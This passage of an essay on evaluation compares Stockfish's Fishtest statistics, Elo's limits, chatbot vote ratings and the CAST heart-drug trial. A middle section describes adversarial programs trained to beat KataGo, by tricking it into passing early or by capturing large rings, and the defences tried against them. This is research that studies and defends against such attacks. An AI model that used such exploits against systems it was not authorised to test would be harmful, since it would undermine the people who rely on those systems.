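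Shin Jin-seo played three games against KataGo in Seoul in July 2026, losing the first and winning the next two (권, 2026, *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*). He won the second with a two-stone head start (천, 2026, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*). He claimed only to have narrowed the gap, not to have beaten AI (김, 2026, *신진서 “AI를 이긴 것이 아니라… 격차를 줄였다는 확신*). This is a fair reading, though three games are little evidence even of a narrower gap. If the head start had made the sides exactly equal, he would have had a 50% chance of winning at least two of the three games.

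Professionals now study engine moves they once called mistakes, so their agreement with an engine is weaker evidence that a move is good than it used to be. When AlphaGo Zero arrived at an opening that professionals already played, two independent sources supported it. When a professional who trained with KataGo approves of KataGo's opening today, they may be repeating what they learned from it. A developer who scored a new engine by its agreement with today's professionals would partly be measuring its agreement with KataGo. Games from before 2016 avoid this problem, but they contain the mistakes professionals made before they learned from engines.

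Shared habits could also hide an engine's errors. In 2021 the ten most common corner sequences made up 66.8% of those begun by the top tenth of players and 52.6% of those begun by the bottom tenth. If engines overrate one of these sequences, the strongest players now play fewer games with the alternatives that could reveal the error.

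## 2013 to 2026: how engines are tested and where ratings mislead

An engine's grades for single moves do little to help developers improve that engine, because it grades its own mistakes as correct. The developers of Stockfish, the open-source chess engine that AlphaZero beat in 2017, therefore judge changes by game results. Since 2013 they have used Fishtest, a network of volunteers' computers that plays the changed version against the current one. Fishtest can detect improvements far too small for a human opponent to notice, but the gains it measures are specific to the opponents, time limits and opening positions used. A program with a very high rating can also lose almost every game to an opponent that exploits one weakness.

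### How Fishtest works

In the process described in Stockfish's *Welcome to Fishtest*, a developer submits new code to a server, and volunteers' computers download the old and new versions, play games between them in the background and send back the results. The server ends the test once the evidence is strong enough. It also looks for computers whose results differ suspiciously from the others', according to Stockfish's *Statistical Methods and Algorithms in Fishtest*.

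Most changes to Stockfish have to pass two tests. Each side gets 10 seconds per game plus 0.1 seconds per move in the first test, and six times as much in the second, according to Stockfish's *Creating my first test*. If a change only simplifies the code, developers just have to show that it probably hasn't made the engine weaker. The maintainers can still reject a change that passes, for example because it makes the program too complicated.

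Most changes proposed for a chess engine fail when tested. For version 15, the Stockfish project reported that developers tested nearly 13,000 changes and kept the best 200, or about 1.5%. Volunteers' computers played roughly a billion games in a year to test them. The people who proposed these changes knew a lot about chess programming, but they couldn't tell in advance which ones would work.

### Playing each opening twice

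White moves first and has a small advantage. *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (2025) puts White's average score in human chess at about 54 to 56%. Fishtest removes this advantage from the comparison by playing two games from each opening position, with colours swapped for the second.

Draws are a harder problem because frequent draws keep a stronger engine's rating lead small, as they did in AlphaZero's second match with Stockfish. According to Stockfish's FAQ, top engines draw close to 100% of their games against each other when they start from a balanced position and have a reasonable amount of time.

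Testers therefore start strong engines from positions where White is clearly better but does not always win. A slightly stronger engine will then sometimes win with White and draw with Black, scoring 1½ points out of 2. In Pohl (2026), an independent series of engine tests, White won 36.4% of 27,000 games from such openings and drew 63.4%. Black won 40 games.

The choice of openings can change the measured lead a lot. Suppose engine A is slightly stronger than engine B. In 100 games from balanced openings, A wins two and draws 98, which is a lead of 7 Elo points. The same engines then play 50 pairs of games from unbalanced openings. A wins with White and draws with Black in 20 pairs, and B does the same in five. In the other 25 pairs, White wins both games. A now scores 57.5%, a lead of 53 Elo points.

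The unbalanced openings also give much clearer evidence that A is stronger. A's score is 3.3 standard errors above 50%, compared with 1.4 in the balanced games. This is why Chess Programming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* recommends biased openings for strong engines and balanced ones for weaker engines, whose games are less likely to be drawn. According to a user in the forum thread *ELO rating*, Stockfish's progress tests stopped using balanced openings in June 2023, when decisive games had become too rare to be worth the computing time.

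### A test of 21,424 games

In February 2026 a developer proposed new values for some of Stockfish's numerical settings, tuned for games with very long thinking times. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260218-0454* (2026) lists the results. In the first long test, the changed version won 5,638 games, lost 5,387 and drew 10,399. Its average score was

(5,638 + 10,399/2) / 21,424 = 0.50586

Near an even score, each extra percentage point is worth about 7 rating points, so this is a gain of about 4.1 Elo.

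The uncertainty in the gain depends on whether the tester treats the games singly or in pairs. Individual games, scored 1, 0.5 or 0, have a standard deviation of 0.359, so the standard error of the average is 0.359/√21,424, or 0.00245. That is about 1.7 Elo, so the gain is 2.4 standard errors.

The 10,712 pairs divide as follows:

| Changed version's points from the pair | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
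| 0 | 2 |
| ½ | 1,925 |
| 1 | 6,607 |
| 1½ | 2,176 |
| 2 | 2 |

If each pair counts as one result, its average score per game has a standard deviation of 0.155. The standard error is then 0.155/√10,712, or 0.0015, which is about 1.0 Elo. The gain is still 4.1 Elo, now 3.9 standard errors above zero. Using pairs improves precision as much as playing 2.7 times as many games.

The reason is that the opening decided many of the games. The totals imply that 3,149 of the 6,607 level pairs were two draws, and that each version won once in the other 3,458. Those 3,458 pairs supplied 6,916 of the 11,025 decisive games, or 63%. A calculation based on single games treats all these wins and losses as luck. Scoring the games in pairs cancels them out, leaving mainly the 4,105 pairs in which one version did better from the same position.

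### Normalised Elo and when to stop

Fishtest sets its pass marks in normalised Elo, which measures a lead relative to the noise in the results:

normalised Elo = 347 × (average score − 0.5) / standard deviation per game

For paired games, the standard deviation per game is the standard deviation for pairs multiplied by √2, which gives 0.155 × 1.414 = 0.219. The February gain is therefore 347 × 0.00586 / 0.219, or about 9.3 normalised Elo. The factor of 347 makes normalised Elo agree with ordinary Elo for nearly equal players whose games are independent and never drawn.

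The advantage of normalised Elo, according to Stockfish, is that the expected length of a test depends only on the pass marks, not on the draw rate or the openings. But it is easy to confuse with ordinary Elo. *Stockfish 20251130 rocks!* (Jouni, 2025) gives a match result that was 42 points in ordinary Elo and 103 in normalised Elo.

Stopping a test as soon as the lead reaches two standard errors makes false alarms more likely. Even a useless change has lucky streaks, and each look at the results is another chance to stop during one. Five evenly spaced looks raise the risk from 5% to about 14%.

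Fishtest instead uses a sequential probability ratio test, which allows continuous checking. The test compares two hypotheses, in this case that the change is worth 0 or 2 normalised Elo. As results arrive, the server calculates how much more likely they would be under one hypothesis than the other. It stops the test when the ratio reaches about 19 to 1 in either direction. This limits the chance of passing a worthless change and the chance of rejecting one worth 2 points to about 5% each.

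The server works with the natural logarithm of the ratio, which is 2.94 at the limit. For small leads, the logarithm is approximately

number of games × 2 × (observed lead − 1) / 347²

In the formula, 2 is the gap between the hypotheses and 1 is their midpoint. With 21,424 games and an observed lead of 9.3, the result is 2.95. The unrounded figures give 2.94, the value at which the server stopped the test. A change worth exactly 2 normalised Elo would need about 160,000 games on average. Large improvements therefore pass quickly, which frees the volunteers' computers to test other ideas.

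Tests that stop on success tend to stop during good runs, so the raw figure of 4.1 Elo is probably somewhat too high. Stockfish's developers use a separate formula to estimate gains from sequential tests. The February change also passed a second long test of 33,410 games with stricter limits, where its raw gain was 3.0 Elo. Requiring two passes lets fewer worthless changes through by luck. If 13,000 worthless changes each had a 5% chance of passing a test, about 650 would pass the first and about 33 would pass both.

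The same change made Stockfish weaker in fast games. Over 17,504 games with a short time limit, the changed version won 4,420 and lost 4,704, a loss of about 5.6 Elo with a standard error of 1.4. The developers expected this loss, ran the test to confirm it, and accepted the change anyway. The change improved Stockfish only when it had plenty of time, so testers with only the short games would have concluded that it made the engine weaker.

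### Stockfish 18 and 19

Small gains add up over hundreds of changes. The Stockfish project announced version 18 in early 2026 and reported a gain of up to 46 Elo over version 17, with four times as many game pairs won as lost. Version 19 followed in September, with a reported gain of up to 44 Elo over version 18 and more than three times as many pairs won as lost.

Pohl measured smaller gains, of about 29 points for version 18 and 30 for version 19, in tests that gave each engine 30 minutes plus five seconds per move and a single processor thread. Both sets of figures can be right, because "up to" describes the most favourable conditions and Pohl's were different. The independent tests confirm that each version was clearly stronger than the last, but they don't support 44 or 46 as a general figure.

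Measuring ratings precisely takes a lot of computing time. One of Pohl's test runs has 3,000 games, takes five days and leaves a margin of error of about 8 points either way. A development version from October 2026 was 9 points ahead of Stockfish 19, barely more than that margin. Fishtest can detect differences of two or three points only because so many people lend it their computers.

### A scale without a zero

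Because Elo ratings measure only differences between players, Pohl fixed Stockfish 19 at 3,905 points and calculated the other ratings relative to it. Pohl calls the unit "Celo", for computer Elo, to discourage comparison with human ratings. According to Stockfish's FAQ, rating the engine on a human scale is almost impossible.

For some smaller games, testers can set zero on the rating scale at perfect play. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) did this for Hex, in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. A program called MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9 by 9, so the paper gave it a rating of zero. On this scale, a program rated −200 is 200 points short of perfect play. Nobody can do this for full chess or Go, where ratings compare players with each other but don't measure how far they are from perfect play.

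The mix of opponents can distort the ranking of programs as well as their ratings. Rock, paper, scissors is the simplest case. If one program always plays rock, another paper and a third scissors, each wins one match and loses one, so all three get the same rating. Now add a second program that always plays scissors. Rock now has two opponents it always beats, so its rating rises to 92 points above scissors and 183 above paper. The Elo formula then predicts that rock will score 74% against paper, but rock still loses every game to paper.

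*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) warns that such copies can inflate a rating, by accident or on purpose. It proposes Nash averaging, which gives extra copies no extra influence. The paper also applies this method to the Atari video games that researchers used to compare learning programs with people. An ordinary average lets a program gain from many similar games it happens to be good at. Under Nash averaging, human players tied with the best programs, so whether the machines had passed human level depended partly on how researchers weighted the games.

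### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

Elo ratings cannot describe a cycle in which A is expected to beat B, B to beat C, and C to beat A. If A is rated higher than B, and B higher than C, then A must be rated higher than C, so the formula predicts that A will beat C.

This happened with early versions of AlphaGo. Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2018), in *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, found a cycle when they added Zen, an unrelated Go program, to a comparison of AlphaGo versions. Two of the versions, one using the value network and one using the policy network, formed the cycle with Zen. Balduzzi and colleagues compared the results with the Elo predictions:

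| First player against second | First player's actual win rate | Elo prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Value-network version against policy-network version | 70% | 41% |
| Policy-network version against Zen | 100% | 67% |
| Zen against value-network version | 60% | 42% |

The ratings predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three matches. Balduzzi and colleagues then gave each program two extra numbers, which describe its style rather than its general strength. The extended formula predicted the right favourite in all three, with win rates of 72%, 98% and 55%. However, it no longer gives a single ranking of the programs from best to worst.

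How much this matters for chess and Go is less clear. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) says that experts consider both games mostly free of cycles, unlike the video game StarCraft II. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) looked for three-way cycles in human games played online. It found a pattern shaped like a spinning top, with many cycles among mid-strength styles of play and few among the strongest. On this view, ratings should be most reliable for the strongest players, but the programs that researchers trained to beat KataGo are a large exception.

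### Programs trained to beat KataGo

KataGo learned by playing against itself, so it mostly practised against opponents that played as it did. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained other programs only to beat KataGo. These programs played many games against a fixed copy of it and learned from their own moves. They made only legal moves, and they could use KataGo's network to predict its replies but had no access to the network's internal settings.

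Their first program won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the program was ahead under the scoring rules for computer play. A human would have thought KataGo was winning easily. The researchers then prevented KataGo from passing early, and the program lost all 1,000 of its next games.

The second program found a weakness in KataGo's play itself. It led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captured the ring. KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games when it ran 4,096 simulations per move, which is enough to make it much stronger than any human. It still lost 72% of 50 games with 10 million simulations per move, which take over an hour on good home equipment. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, and often until one move before.

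Yet ordinary amateurs beat this program, even though they lose to professionals, who lose to KataGo. The program's 97.3% score against KataGo implies a rating more than 600 points above KataGo's, which makes no sense for a player that loses to amateurs.

People can learn the trick too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the program's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot nine free stones, a head start that would almost never let a human professional lose. Other players have used the same approach against several other engines, including Leela Zero and FineArt, so the weakness is not limited to one copy of KataGo.

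A rating can hide a weakness like this because it averages over the positions that opponents happen to reach. Suppose an engine scores 90% in ordinary games, but 1% of its opponents know a trick that always beats it. Its average score falls to 89.1%, which lowers its rating by only 17 points. If more opponents learn the trick, the rating will fall even though the engine has not changed.

### How well the defences work

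KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with these rings. By May 2023 the original attacking program won none of 50 games against the updated engine, even when KataGo searched very little. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 simulations per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. One alternative was to alternate nine rounds of training between attacker and defender. The other replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which combines information from across the board differently. The table gives results for attackers that had the chance to train against each defence:

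| Version of the engine | Simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more of this training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more still | 65,536 | 56% |
| Engine after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Engine with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

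The attacks also improved, so the rise from 47% to 65% doesn't mean that more training on these positions made KataGo worse. The defences helped in some cases. A new attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round engine at 512 simulations per move, but only 4% at 4,096. Attackers now generally need more computing power to succeed, though still much less than the defender used.

It is easier to defend an engine against a known attack than against attacks in general. After nine rounds of training against attackers, the engine beat almost all of them, but it lost to new ones that used rings of a slightly different size or shape. People see little difference between these rings and can defend against all of them in much the same way. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated trick that gets KataGo to give away two stones for nothing. An attacker using this trick beat the December 2023 version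 in 91% of games at 512 simulations per move, but the trick worked less well when KataGo searched more.

Wins against professionals therefore show that KataGo is better than they are in the games professionals usually play, but not that it avoids every mistake a professional would avoid. More ordinary games would not have revealed the problem, since KataGo had been public for years before researchers trained programs to look for it. Game results did reveal it once KataGo played those programs.

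### Ratings built from votes

Many chatbot rankings use a formula like Elo's, but with evidence other than game results. On Chatbot Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched in 2023, a user types a request, gets answers from two unnamed AI models, and votes for the better answer. The site counts the vote as a win for that model and uses the formula to turn wins and losses into ratings.

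If model A wins 64% of its votes against model B, it is rated about 100 points higher. This gap correctly predicts that the next voter will probably prefer A, but it does not measure whether A's answers are more accurate. Suppose both models answer a hard medical question and A's answer is wrong but clear and confident. If 64 out of 100 voters prefer it, A gains rating points for a mistake that most voters could not detect.

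More votes make the rating more precise but don't correct this problem, just as more random rollouts don't correct a bad chess program's errors. Expert voters would spot more mistakes, but the rating would then have the same ceiling as any measure of agreement with experts.

Votes can still be good evidence when the aim is to please the user. Users know whether a joke made them laugh, but if they vote on a recipe before trying it, they are only predicting how it will turn out.

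### Language models playing each other

The rules of the game determine the winner in contests between language models, as they do for engines. Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a data science platform owned by Google, launched Game Arena in August 2025. Chessdom lists eight models in the arena's first chess contest, from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The models received the position as text, could not use an engine, and had no software to check that their moves were legal. A model could therefore lose by making illegal moves as well as through poor strategy.

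OpenAI's o3 won a three-day exhibition tournament, but the organisers based the ranking on a larger set of games in which every model played every other. Chessdom reports at least 40 games per pairing, while Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* describes more than a hundred. With 40 games and no draws, the standard error for two equal players is about 55 Elo. Each of the eight models plays about 280 games, which reduces the error to about 21 Elo. This is enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but not to rank close rivals.

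*Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the top two chess ratings by February 2026. Google was also running the contest, which would be a serious worry if its staff were judging the answers. Because the rules of chess decide who wins, they have much less room for favouritism, although the organisers still choose the games, the time limits and how to present the position.

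Kelly also announced contests in poker and Werewolf. Poker involves luck in the cards, so a reliable comparison takes many more hands than it would games of chess. In Werewolf, "villagers" try to identify hidden "werewolves" through discussion and voting, while the werewolves try to mislead them. The Gemini models led in Werewolf too. The rules decide which team wins, but a player succeeds by persuading the other players, which in this contest are also language models. A high rating is therefore evidence of skill at persuading those models, and people might be harder or easier to fool.

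Chess ratings for language models also depend on what is inside the system. In October 2026, researchers at Princeton released Queen, a language model that plays chess and explains its moves. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* (2026) reports a grandmaster-level rating of 2,697. But Queen contains a network from the engine Leela Chess Zero that evaluates the board, and this network is rated 2,987 by itself. At those ratings, the network alone should score about 84% against the complete system.

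Without the engine's network, Queen's language model lost all 32 of its games and was rated 514. The 2,697 is a fair rating for Queen as a whole, but most of its chess skill comes from the network. The 514 is much less certain, because losing every game shows only that the language model was far weaker than its opponents.

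## Medicine since the 1980s: overturning expert opinion with patient outcomes

Doctors have also learned from patient outcomes that some widely shared views were wrong, but it took years, and patients died because of the mistakes. In the 1980s many cardiologists gave heart attack survivors drugs that steadied the heartbeat, expecting them to prevent sudden deaths. A randomised trial then found that two of the drugs more than doubled the death rate.

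### Why cardiologists expected the drugs to save lives

After a heart attack, the heart's main pumping chambers often contract too early, producing extra beats that patients may not notice. DeMets and Friedman, in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, report that patients with more of these beats had a fourfold higher death rate. Extra beats can also turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that soon kills unless someone restarts the heart with an electric shock. A drug that suppressed the extra beats therefore seemed likely to save lives.

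Encainide and flecainide suppressed extra heartbeats very well, and patients tolerated both drugs better than older ones. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved both for serious rhythm disorders, and doctors also began prescribing them for milder ones. The number of extra beats was a surrogate endpoint, a quick measurement used in place of the outcome that matters to the patient. A portable recorder could show within a day or so that a drug had lowered this number, but nobody had shown that patients lived longer. Testing Treatments' *Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack* reports that a 1983 review of the trials found no evidence that such drugs reduced deaths.

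Experts agreed less about rhythm drugs than the prescriptions suggest. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias* (Leefmann, 2021) summarises Bennett Holman's research on a conference that the FDA and drug companies organised to decide what evidence new rhythm drugs would need. Bernard Lown, a prominent supporter of the theory that extra beats trigger sudden death, had already warned that only a minority of patients with extra beats needed treatment for them. On Holman's account, the cardiologist who led the expert panel had industry support and prevented critical discussion, and the FDA accepted suppression of extra beats as a surrogate outcome. The companies then promoted the drugs through seminars and reprinted studies.

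DeMets and Friedman, by contrast, describe the belief in suppression as a consensus. Both accounts can be right, because most doctors would have seen the published agreement but not the dispute behind it. Either way, a system graded in 1988 on how often it agreed with doctors who prescribed these drugs would have scored higher for recommending them.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute sponsored the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to find out whether suppressing the extra beats saved lives. A pilot study of about 500 patients had confirmed that the drugs suppressed them and had found no major toxicity. But its designers had not set it up to test safety or survival, as Maloney (1989), in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, points out. The main trial began in June 1987, with a target of 4,400 patients.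 It worked as follows:

1. Doctors recruited heart attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour but few or no symptoms.
2. Each patient tried one or more of three drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) until one reduced the extra beats by at least 80%. Patients whose rhythm got worse, or who could not tolerate the drugs, left the study.
3. Chance assigned each remaining patient either to the drug that had worked or to a matching placebo. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew which.
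4. The researchers compared deaths in the two groups.

By the end of March 1989, 1,727 of 2,309 recruits had passed the second step. Every patient in the comparison had therefore already responded to a drug, so any survival benefit from suppression should have appeared among them.

Instead, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide (7.7%) died over an average of ten months, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). The death rate was 2.5 times as high on the drugs, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 4.5. One extra patient died for every 22 who took them. The organisers stopped this part of the trial in April 1989.

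The final report, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), added events that clinics had reported late:

| Cause | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbed heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

The report's abstract describes all 89 patients as having died. But the fuller table that DeMets and Friedman reproduce shows that doctors had revived eight of them after a cardiac arrest, seven taking the drugs and one taking placebo.

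The drugs suppressed the extra beats, but more patients died of disturbed heart rhythms, and the researchers could not explain why. They found no difference between the groups in fainting, heart failure, repeat heart attacks or other nonfatal problems, so doctors had little warning that a patient was in danger.

An individual doctor could hardly have discovered the harm. Among 20 patients like those in the trial, an average of about 1.5 would die within ten months with the drugs and 0.6 without them. Even with the drugs, there was about a one-in-five chance that all 20 would survive, and a death soon after a heart attack would not have seemed unusual.

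By 1989 too few patients had taken moricizine to judge it, and its early results were slightly favourable, so the researchers continued with that drug alone. In the first trial, everyone had taken an active drug during the second step, so there was no placebo group to show whether the drugs were killing people in those first weeks. The new trial corrected this by randomly assigning patients to moricizine or placebo from the start. In the first two weeks, seventeen patients died on moricizine and three on placebo, and the researchers stopped this trial too in 1991. If encainide and flecainide also killed patients in the opening weeks, the 1989 comparison understated the harm, because it left those deaths out.

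### 396 reversed practices

Other trials besides CAST have overturned established practices. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam et al., 2019) searched for medical reversals, which are practices already in use that a randomised trial finds to be no better than an older or lesser treatment. It covered 3,017 randomised trials of medical practices, drawn from 15 years of *JAMA* and *The Lancet* and seven years of the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

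Of these trials, 1,373 tested new practices. The other 1,644 tested established ones, and 415 of those were published with a negative conclusion about the practice. Herrera-Perez and colleagues then dropped 19 of the 415 because systematic reviews, which combine the evidence from many trials, had contradicted them. The remaining 396 make up 13% of all the trials and 24% of those that tested established practices.

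One of the 396 concerns a machine that compresses the chest after a cardiac arrest. In a trial of 767 patients, 3.1% of those treated with the machine left hospital with good brain function, compared with 7.5% of those given manual compressions. The machine had looked like an obvious improvement because its compressions are steady, while those of paramedics become shallower and slower as they tire.

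The 24% can't be generalized to all of medicine, because researchers are more likely to test practices they already doubt, and journal editors may prefer surprising results. The share also varies between fields. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, a similar survey of cancer journals, found 64 reversals among 495 trials of established practices, or 13%.

The evidence for the 396 cases also varies greatly in strength. Systematic reviews confirmed 209 of them, were inconclusive on 109, and did not exist for the other 78. Each case is one trial, so a practice can be counted more than once. The 20 examples that Herrera-Perez and colleagues describe in detail include two trials of the same kind of heart bypass surgery. The evidence against the sleeping pill zopiclone, another of the 20 examples, comes from a trial with 16 patients on the drug and 12 on placebo.

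Some of the "reversed" practices may work. One trial followed 160,921 women for almost 11 years to test yearly mammograms from about the age of 40. Women invited for screening had 17% fewer breast cancer deaths, with a plausible range from 34% fewer to 4% more. Herrera-Perez and colleagues count this as a reversal because the difference was not statistically significant, but the result is compatible with a worthwhile benefit. Even a trial this large could not settle the question, because few of the women died of breast cancer.

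### How many patients a trial needs

The number of patients needed in each of two equal groups is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the death rate without the treatment and p₂ the death rate with it. The usual test of significance requires a difference of at least 1.96 standard errors. Adding 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of passing that test if the treatment works as well as assumed. This chance is called the trial's power.

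For a treatment that lowers mortality from 10% to 8%,

n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.0736) / 0.02² ≈ 3,200

The researchers would have to enrol 6,400 people to find a difference of 64 deaths. They would expect 320 deaths in the untreated group and 256 in the treated one.

Smaller benefits take far more patients, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number. To detect a fall of 0.6 percentage points, from 10% to 9.4%, each group needs

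n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.0852) / 0.006² ≈ 38,000

Stockfish's developers detected about the same margin above an even score in 21,424 games, while the medical trial would need 76,000 people. The benefit would still be worth finding, because it would save 600 lives per 100,000 patients treated.

These figures hold only if everyone takes the treatment they are assigned. If a fifth of the treated group stops taking a drug that lowers mortality from 10% to 8%, the group's death rate falls only to about 8.4%, and the trial needs 5,100 patients per group instead of 3,200.

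Patients who move away or stop answering letters cause a different problem. In the trial of 6,400 people, suppose the researchers lose touch with 320 patients in each group, or a tenth. Among the rest, they count 288 deaths without the treatment and 230 with it, which is 58 fewer. But the treatment may have made some patients too ill to attend. If 58 more of the missing patients died in the treated group than in the other, both groups had the same number of deaths. Enrolling more patients would not remove this doubt, because the researchers would also lose touch with more of them.

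Outcomes also take time to appear. CAST's organisers planned three years of recruitment and based their target on the deaths they expected over three years of follow-up. One reversal in the 2019 survey involved an implant that the FDA approved in 2005 for inflammation inside the eye. A trial published in 2017 found that after seven years, patients with the implant had worse vision than patients treated with ordinary drugs.

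Even a very large trial can leave it unclear whether a treatment helps or harms. A trial in Ghana gave vitamin A or a placebo to almost 23,000 newborn babies, and the death rates were 24.5 per 1,000 with the vitamin and 21.8 with the placebo. The result is compatible with anything from a 5% reduction in deaths to a 33% increase.

### When surrogate endpoints fail

Using a surrogate endpoint avoids most of this expense. If a drug suppresses extra beats in 60% of patients and a placebo does so in 20%, the same formula gives about 20 patients per group, and each patient needs only about a day of recording. A drug company can finish such a study before a trial that counts deaths has recruited its first hundred patients.

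Measuring a surrogate doesn't help if the surrogate improves and the patient doesn't. This can happen when the surrogate is only a sign of the danger. For example, a scar on the heart might cause extra beats and also make the heart prone to stop. Suppressing the beats would then leave the scar as dangerous as before. It can also happen when a drug has a second, harmful effect. If, for every 100 patients, a drug prevents one death by suppressing extra beats but causes six in another way, it kills five more people than it saves. A recording of the heartbeat would show only that the extra beats had been suppressed. CAST could not establish which of these explanations was right, or whether both were.

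Researchers can trust a surrogate when a treatment affects the outcome only by changing the surrogate. But they usually need trials that measure the outcome itself to find out whether this is true, and a new drug may have side effects that earlier drugs lacked.

Beta-blockers, another class of heart drug, show how a surrogate can favour the wrong treatment. *Data and Safety Monitoring in the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial* (Friedman, DeMets and Hardy) describes a trial that compared the beta-blocker propranolol with placebo in 3,837 people who had recently had a heart attack. The trial ended nine months early because propranolol clearly reduced deaths. Maloney notes that the benefit of beta-blockers seemed unrelated to whether they suppressed extra beats. These trials did not compare propranolol directly with encainide, but a doctor choosing between them by their effect on extra beats could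 easily have picked encainide, which increased deaths.

Cancer researchers have had similar disappointments with tumour shrinkage. Delivering chemotherapy directly into the liver shrinks tumours there more often than giving it through a vein. But in a trial of 290 patients whose bowel cancer had spread to the liver, median survival was 14.7 months for those treated directly in the liver and 14.8 months for those treated through a vein. In 2008 the FDA approved the drug bevacizumab for advanced breast cancer under a programme that accepts early evidence such as surrogate endpoints. In 2011, when the drug cost $88,000 per patient per year, the FDA withdrew the approval after trials had failed to show that patients lived longer.

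Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, write that in the 1990s medicine moved away from relying on individual experts' opinions and surrogate endpoints, and towards outcomes that matter to patients. They argue that developers of medical AI are now repeating both mistakes.

### Consent and equipoise

A doctor who wants to enrol a patient in a trial needs the patient's consent and has a duty to offer the best treatment known. That duty seems to conflict with choosing the treatment at random.

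One way to reconcile them is to allow a trial only if the doctor is personally undecided between the treatments, a state called equipoise. *Rehabilitating equipoise* (2003) traces this condition to Charles Fried. Freedman (1987), in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, objects to a strict version he calls theoretical equipoise, which requires the evidence for the two treatments to balance exactly. Researchers usually propose a trial because early evidence favours one treatment, so the evidence is unbalanced before the first patient enrols. Even if it were balanced then, the first pair of patients with different results would upset the balance.

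Freedman proposes clinical equipoise instead. Under this standard, a trial is ethical if expert doctors honestly disagree about which treatment is better, or soon will, and if its design makes it likely to settle the disagreement. A doctor who prefers treatment B may then enrol patients, as long as the doctor accepts that competent colleagues prefer A. If the preference is strong and based on more than a hunch, the doctor may have to disclose it to the patient.

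A patient might reply that this is exactly when to follow their own doctor, who has examined them and thinks B is better. Freedman answers that such a patient is free to refuse, but that good medicine depends on evidence that can convince the profession, not on one doctor's guess. The CAST results support him, since many doctors were confident in drugs that turned out to be deadly.

Freedman's standard is harder to defend when one side's evidence is strong but has not yet persuaded the other. Disagreement may then continue because some doctors are stubborn, which harms patients assigned to the worse treatment. Freedman partly allows for this by asking what an open-minded doctor would conclude from the evidence. *Equipoise and the Criteria for Reasonable Action*, by Evans and London, also defends a form of equipoise as a standard for both starting and ending trials.

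### When to stop a trial

An independent board usually reviews the deaths while a trial is running. Like Fishtest, it needs a stopping rule so that repeated looks at the data don't cause false alarms. CAST's planners had designed a test for benefit only, since they did not aim to prove harm. Before the first patient enrolled, the trial's board added a limit for harm, although its members did not expect to need it.

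In September 1988 the board saw figures for two groups labelled X and Y, without knowing which had taken the drugs. Three of 576 patients in group X had died suddenly, as had 19 of 571 in group Y. The board decided not to find out which group was which, because these 22 deaths were only about 5% of the number it expected by the end of the trial, and because the trial was meant to study long-term use.

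Y was the drug group, and DeMets and Friedman later calculated that the difference had already crossed the limit for harm. But clinics had been slow to report ten other deaths, seven of them on placebo, so the true count was 22 deaths in the drug group and 10 in the placebo group. If the drugs had made no difference, at least 19 of 22 deaths would have fallen in the drug group by chance in about one trial in 2,300, and at least 22 of 32 in about one trial in 40. If the board had stopped the trial in September, its evidence would have weakened as the late reports came in.

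By April 1989, 33 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died suddenly, compared with 9 taking a placebo, and the board recommended stopping both drugs. The trial had recorded only about 15% of the deaths it was designed to detect. DeMets and Friedman describe the choice as a balance between two groups of patients. Waiting too long harms patients in the trial, but stopping too soon may leave doctors unconvinced, and they would keep prescribing the drug to patients outside it.

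Doctors were angry that many of them learned the result from newspapers and television, at the same time as their patients. The Ohio State Medical Association considered a resolution asking agencies to inform doctors first. According to Maloney, the agencies thought this would have taken months and that more people might have died as a result.

### Treatments that every expert rejects

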